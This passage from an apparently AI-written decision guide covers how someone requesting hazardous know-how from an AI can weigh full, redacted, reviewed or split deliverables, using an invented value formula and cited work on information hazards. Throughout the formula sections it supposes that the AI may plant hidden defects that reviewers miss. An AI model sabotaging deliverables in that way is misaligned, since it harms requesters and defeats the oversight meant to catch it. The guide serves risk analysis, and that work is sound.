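Many deliverables will never need a repair, so it hardly matters who could repair them. A company that asks which of 32 alloys to test no longer needs the answer once the test is over. A patch may only have to hold until the maintainers replace the library next month. If an artifact needs two repairs a year on average, it has a 15% chance of needing any if it stays in use for a month, but will almost certainly need several if it stays in use for ten years. A requester who needs the artifact for only a month can reasonably accept dependence on the AI and forgo remedies.

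She has to be honest about how long she will need the deliverable, because temporary patches often stay in place for years. The need can also outlast each deliverable. A vaccine for one winter's flu is useful for a few months, but a country that orders a new one from the same AI every autumn is as dependent as the company with the turbine blades.

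## Choosing a form: hazard removed against losses

Every way of limiting an answer removes some hazard, but usually makes the result less useful and often makes sabotage harder to notice. The requester can compare forms only if she puts these effects on one scale. Researchers seldom do so in writing. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, found that 44% of the papers stated both harms and benefits, but only 7% documented how the authors had weighed them.

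### Three forms of one result

A simple formula shows what the choice depends on. It is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it on real decisions.

net value = *B*·*u* − *H*·*l* − *D*·*s*·(1 − *v*)

- *B* is the benefit of the complete answer, and *u* is the share of it that a given form keeps.
- *H* is the harm if the know-how spreads, and *l* is the chance that it does.
- *D* is the harm from a planted defect, *s* is the probability that the AI planted one, and *v* is the chance that somebody catches it in time.

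Not asking has a value of 0. Suppose *B* = 100, *H* = 400 and *D* = 300, in arbitrary units. She can ask for the full derivation, for an artifact with the derivation redacted, or for the same redacted artifact plus a review in which one cleared expert reads the derivation.

| Form | *u* | *l* | *v* | Value if *s* = 0.1 | Value if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.9 | −23 | −35 |
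| Redacted artifact | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 22 | −50 |
| Redacted artifact with cleared review | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 26 | 2 |

For the redacted artifact at *s* = 0.1, the sum is 80 − 40 − 18 = 22. A requester who mostly trusts the AI should therefore redact, and a review slightly improves the result. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI planted a defect, only the reviewed artifact is worth having, by a small margin.

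The formula leaves out dependence on the AI. She can include it roughly by lowering *u* for an artifact that will need repairs.

### Why distrust changes the order

Redacting removes 80 points of expected harm from leaks and gives up 20 points of benefit, whatever she thinks of the AI. It also raises the chance of missing a defect from 10% to 60%, which adds an expected loss of 150·*s* points. That loss is 15 points for an AI she mostly trusts (*s* = 0.1) and 75 for one she doesn't (*s* = 0.5). The redacted artifact is therefore 45 points better than the full derivation in the first case and 15 points worse in the second. The two forms are equally good at *s* = 0.4.

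By then both have a negative value, so the reversal is no reason to ask for the full derivation. But it means redaction without a review suits only a requester with fairly good reasons to trust the AI. In this example, the redacted artifact is worth having on its own only if *s* is below about 22%.

The reversal also depends on assuming that readers of the full derivation catch 90% of planted defects. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had complete records and fully identified 17%. If reading the derivation raises the chance of catching a defect by less than 20 percentage points, the redacted artifact is still the better choice, even if she is certain of sabotage.

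More reviewers aren't always better. The single reviewer adds 2 points to the leak probability, the figure assumed earlier for any insider. Two more would raise that probability from 12% to about 15%, which would reduce value by 13 points. At *s* = 0.1, missed defects reduce value by only 6 points, so the extra reviewers would lose more value than they could recover. At *s* = 0.5, missed defects reduce value by 30 points, and the extra reviewers are worth having if they catch nearly half of the defects the first reviewer missed.

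### One guess, three answers

With the other numbers fixed, the reviewed artifact is the best choice for any *s* between about 7% and 53%. The requester therefore needs only a rough estimate of *s*, but she does need to know *H*. The next table keeps *s* at 10% and changes only the harm, *H*.

| Form | *H* = 100 | *H* = 400 | *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 67 | −23 | −203 |
| Redacted artifact | 52 | 22 | −38 |
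| Redacted artifact with cleared review | 62 | 26 | −46 |

If the harm is 100, she should ask for everything; if it is 400, she should ask for the reviewed artifact; and if it is 1,000, she shouldn't ask. Hardly anyone could defend an estimate of the harm from a new pathogen or weapon to within a factor of ten, so a single calculated value is of very little use. The formula is more useful for finding out which guesses change the choice of form. If the same form comes out best with both a low guess and a high one, she can stop arguing about that input.

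*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more damage than overestimating it. The formula gives a similar result. If *H* is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000, its average is 550, which is proportionally much closer to the high guess than to the low one, and the best form is worth only 8.

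### Would the know-how help attackers or defenders more?

The best-known guide to *H* and *l* comes from a debate about publishing AI research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing a piece of knowledge prevents more misuse than it causes. Their answer depends on a few factors that a requester can consider in turn.

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? If they would, *l* should include only the chance that her deliverable adds.
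2. Can attackers understand the knowledge and apply it? If only a large state could, far fewer people can cause the harm.
3. Would defenders get it anyway, and can they use it?
4. How many more people would work on a defense if they knew of the danger?
5. Is there an effective defense, and how hard is it to get it to everyone who needs it?

For software flaws, the answers to these questions are often favorable, because a patch is usually available within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted habits of openness from computer security, although AI may not share that field's advantages.

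They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. Who falls into this zone depends on the form of the deliverable. An insight mainly helps people who can turn it into a working tool, while a finished tool also helps people with very little skill. So a requester who asks for a tool instead of an explanation may protect the know-how but still equip the least skilled attackers. She should treat direct misuse of a tool as a separate harm, since *H* covers only the spread of know-how.

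Lewis and colleagues add that the number of attackers matters as well as their skill. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated groups, a requester can share an easily discovered fact widely, because those groups probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may not know it. Lewis and colleagues also observe that the hardest part of a problem is the most hazardous, and that it may be a broadly useful technique or a practical skill instead of the headline result. If so, a requester who redacts only the headline result may leave the most hazardous part in the deliverable.

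*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with limited training in biology perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show whether the same is true of laboratory work. If an attacker can use a deliverable entirely on a computer, the requester should assume that almost anyone can follow it.

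A recent example shows how these questions lead to a mixed form of release. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can manipulate the answers of AI search tools by planting posts online. The researchers published their measurements, partly because manipulators can already buy such services, but withheld the templates for generating the posts. These decisions are consistent because free templates would help people who wouldn't have paid for the services. The measurements mainly help defenders, who need them to decide what to fix first.

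### Later criticism

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step assessment of *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what attackers could do without it. They applied it to seven studies of how people might misuse openly released AI models and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They argue that past disputes were so heated partly because people made different assumptions without stating them.

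They admit that their assessment can't settle whether to release anything, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and ignores what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The formula above includes both, but only with invented numbers. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise classifies the factors and leaves quantifying them to future research.

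*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) takes up Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publishing increasingly capable AI models will probably favor attackers over defenders, but calls the conclusion tentative because so many factors affect it.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is worth asking whether attackers or defenders are ahead, since the goal is to help defenders more either way. That is a fair point about policy for a whole field, but a requester has to choose between particular forms. She still needs to know which form favors defenders more, even if she can't say which side is ahead overall.

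### Giving defenders the result first

She can also decide who gets the deliverable first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study this choice for a company with a new AI model. In their game, each round lasts a week. An attacker tries to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender tries to find the flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere. A step that has probability κ of succeeding each week takes 1/κ weeks on average.

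If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the success rates that Landolt and colleagues use imply an average of about 7 weeks for the attacker and 10 for the defender:

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2

If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, he needs about 12 weeks, and on average the defender ships first:

1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7

In the full calculation, giving the new model to the defender alone cuts the frequency of attacks by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26. Withholding it from both sides gives the defender no such advantage. Giving both sides better models also helps the defender little, because the attacker speeds up too.

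The best length for the head start is much less certain. It is 24 weeks if the game has two flaws and 12 weeks if it has one. The success rates are also guesses, which Landolt and colleagues obtained by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play the role of five security experts. They chose the cost of delay from the range in which a temporary head start is the best policy. When they varied the success rates at random, a head start remained best in 80% to 95% of cases, so the finding that a head start is best is more reliable than the number of weeks.

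The same reasoning applies to a patch or a redacted report. A requester should give it first to the people who can build or ship the defense, provided they can act on it before the news spreads. They may be slow for reasons that don't affect attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that critical industries struggle to adopt AI tools for defense because there is no standard way to assure the tools' quality, while attackers can use whatever works.

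### The four measures compared

The ratings below are judgments based on typical cases.

| Measure | Hazard removed | Ease of checking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow artifact | High for a short answer or a single object, which can carry little of the method. Low for a program, because people can read its code. | Medium. Ordinary tests reveal frequent errors but not a rare trigger. | Medium. It does its job, but the staff can't adapt or repair it. |
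| Deployable defense | Low for a public patch, which can reveal the flaw within hours. High for a repair that attackers can't inspect. | Fairly high. She can run the known attack and see whether it still works, although new code may contain new flaws. | High. It can end the danger, once people install it. |
| Splitting across teams | Medium. An outsider needs several leaks, unless an AI can infer the missing parts. | Low. No team can see whether the parts fit together. | Medium. People can carry out the whole method, but they may miss a hazard that spans two parts. |
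| Redacted derivation | Medium. The gap lasts until somebody rediscovers what is missing, which has taken from two months to about 15 years. | Low without help. Cleared reviewers or a cryptographic proof can raise it. | Medium. Readers get the conclusion and can prepare, but they can't repeat the work or build on it. |

No measure gets the top rating in all three columns. The closest is a defense that attackers can't inspect, such as a repair on a company's own servers. If the problem has a solution of that kind, the requester should usually ask for it first.

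If the requester has to choose among the other forms, the best one depends on how people will use the result. A single recipe may be enough for an engineer, but a company that has to run a hazardous process must either split the method among its staff or let some of them know all of it. A public warning needs a report, so the requester only has to decide what to leave out.

### Which measures work together

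Redaction works well when combined with a cleared reviewer, who can look for sabotage, and a sealed copy of the derivation for later repairs. The requester has to arrange the review herself. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of ten AI safety papers cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person read the papers, but AI safety authors have more reason than most to want such checks.

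Redaction also works well while defenders are building a defense, as secrecy did in the Paraphrase Project. Redaction reduces *l* in the formula during the months before the defense can reduce *H*.

It helps to get a second narrow artifact from an unrelated AI, because comparing the two raises *v* without giving anyone more know-how.

Other combinations waste effort. Redacting a report on a software flaw achieves almost nothing once a public patch reveals the same flaw. Splitting a method across three teams achieves little if each team can ask the AI that devised it unlimited questions.

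Two deliverables can also fill each other's gaps. Suppose the company publishes a report on its alloy that explains every step but omits the proportions of the metals, and then sells the turbine blades. A competitor can buy a blade, measure the proportions and combine them with the report. He would have much more work to do with only the blade or only the report. The team in a reconstruction exercise should therefore have everything an outsider could get, not just the latest deliverable.

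Splitting the work conflicts with reviewing it, because anyone who looks for sabotage across the whole result has to see all the parts. In the example of thirty insiders, one such reviewer raised the risk of a leak from 0.6% to 2.6%. With *H* = 400, that increase amounts to 8 units. The reviewer is therefore worth adding only if she raises the chance of catching a defect by at least 27 percentage points when *s* = 0.1, or about 5 points when *s* = 0.5.

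### When to postpone the request

If *H* is 1,000 in the earlier example, every form has a negative value, and the requester should not make the request yet. Waiting can be right even if one form looks slightly worthwhile, because she can't undo a leak or a publication, and she can still publish a withheld derivation next year.

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions about whether to clear a forest. A chapter in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and time will bring better information. It calls this *quasi-option value*, the increase in expected benefit from being able to decide later.

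Suppose *s* is 0.1, *H* is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000, and she could learn which from six months of study. If she has to choose now, her best choice is the reviewed artifact, worth 62 if *H* is 100 and −46 if it is 1,000, for an average of 8. If she waits, she can ask for the full derivation, worth 67, when *H* turns out to be 100, and for nothing when it turns out to be 1,000. That averages 33.5, so waiting is worth up to 25.5 more than choosing now. Even if the delay halved the benefit *B*, the average would be 11, slightly better than asking now.

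This works only if she learns something. As the OECD chapter points out, a delay that resolves no uncertainty gains nothing. She could use the time to

- run a reconstruction exercise on a harmless problem of similar difficulty, which improves her estimate of *l*,
- plant defects in harmless results and see how many her reviewers find, which measures *v*,
- have auditors test the AI, which may change her estimate of *s*, or
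- help defenders prepare, which lowers *H*.

Waiting also has risks. The chapter's discussion of climate change includes a second irreversible loss, because warming continues while governments wait for better science. Similarly, people may die of a disease while a requester studies whether it is safe to ask for the cure. If an attacker is likely to find the method within months anyway, postponing mainly takes away the defenders' head start. The chapter also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly mattered considerably more than the value of waiting. A requester who hasn't seriously estimated *B* and *H* should do that first.

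Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding how to handle hazardous information before the research begins. One of their examples is a 2001 Australian study in which researchers trying to control mouse populations altered a mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. People feared that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. Once the result existed, defenders of publication could argue that it would warn other laboratories against making the same virus by accident. Some experts also credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. But Lewis and colleagues think a result that could help cause a catastrophe on that scale needs a stronger case for disclosure than the botulinum sequence did.

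With an AI, that means deciding before anyone sends the prompt. The requester should also postpone quietly, because announcing that a question is too dangerous to ask could attract people who would misuse the answer. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program.

She may not have to postpone everything. A yes-or-no answer about whether a known vaccine would work may be safe today, even if a method for designing new ones is not. For the rest, she should write down what would change her decision and when she will review it. Her own team should be able to test that condition, or she may wait for evidence that nobody can produce.
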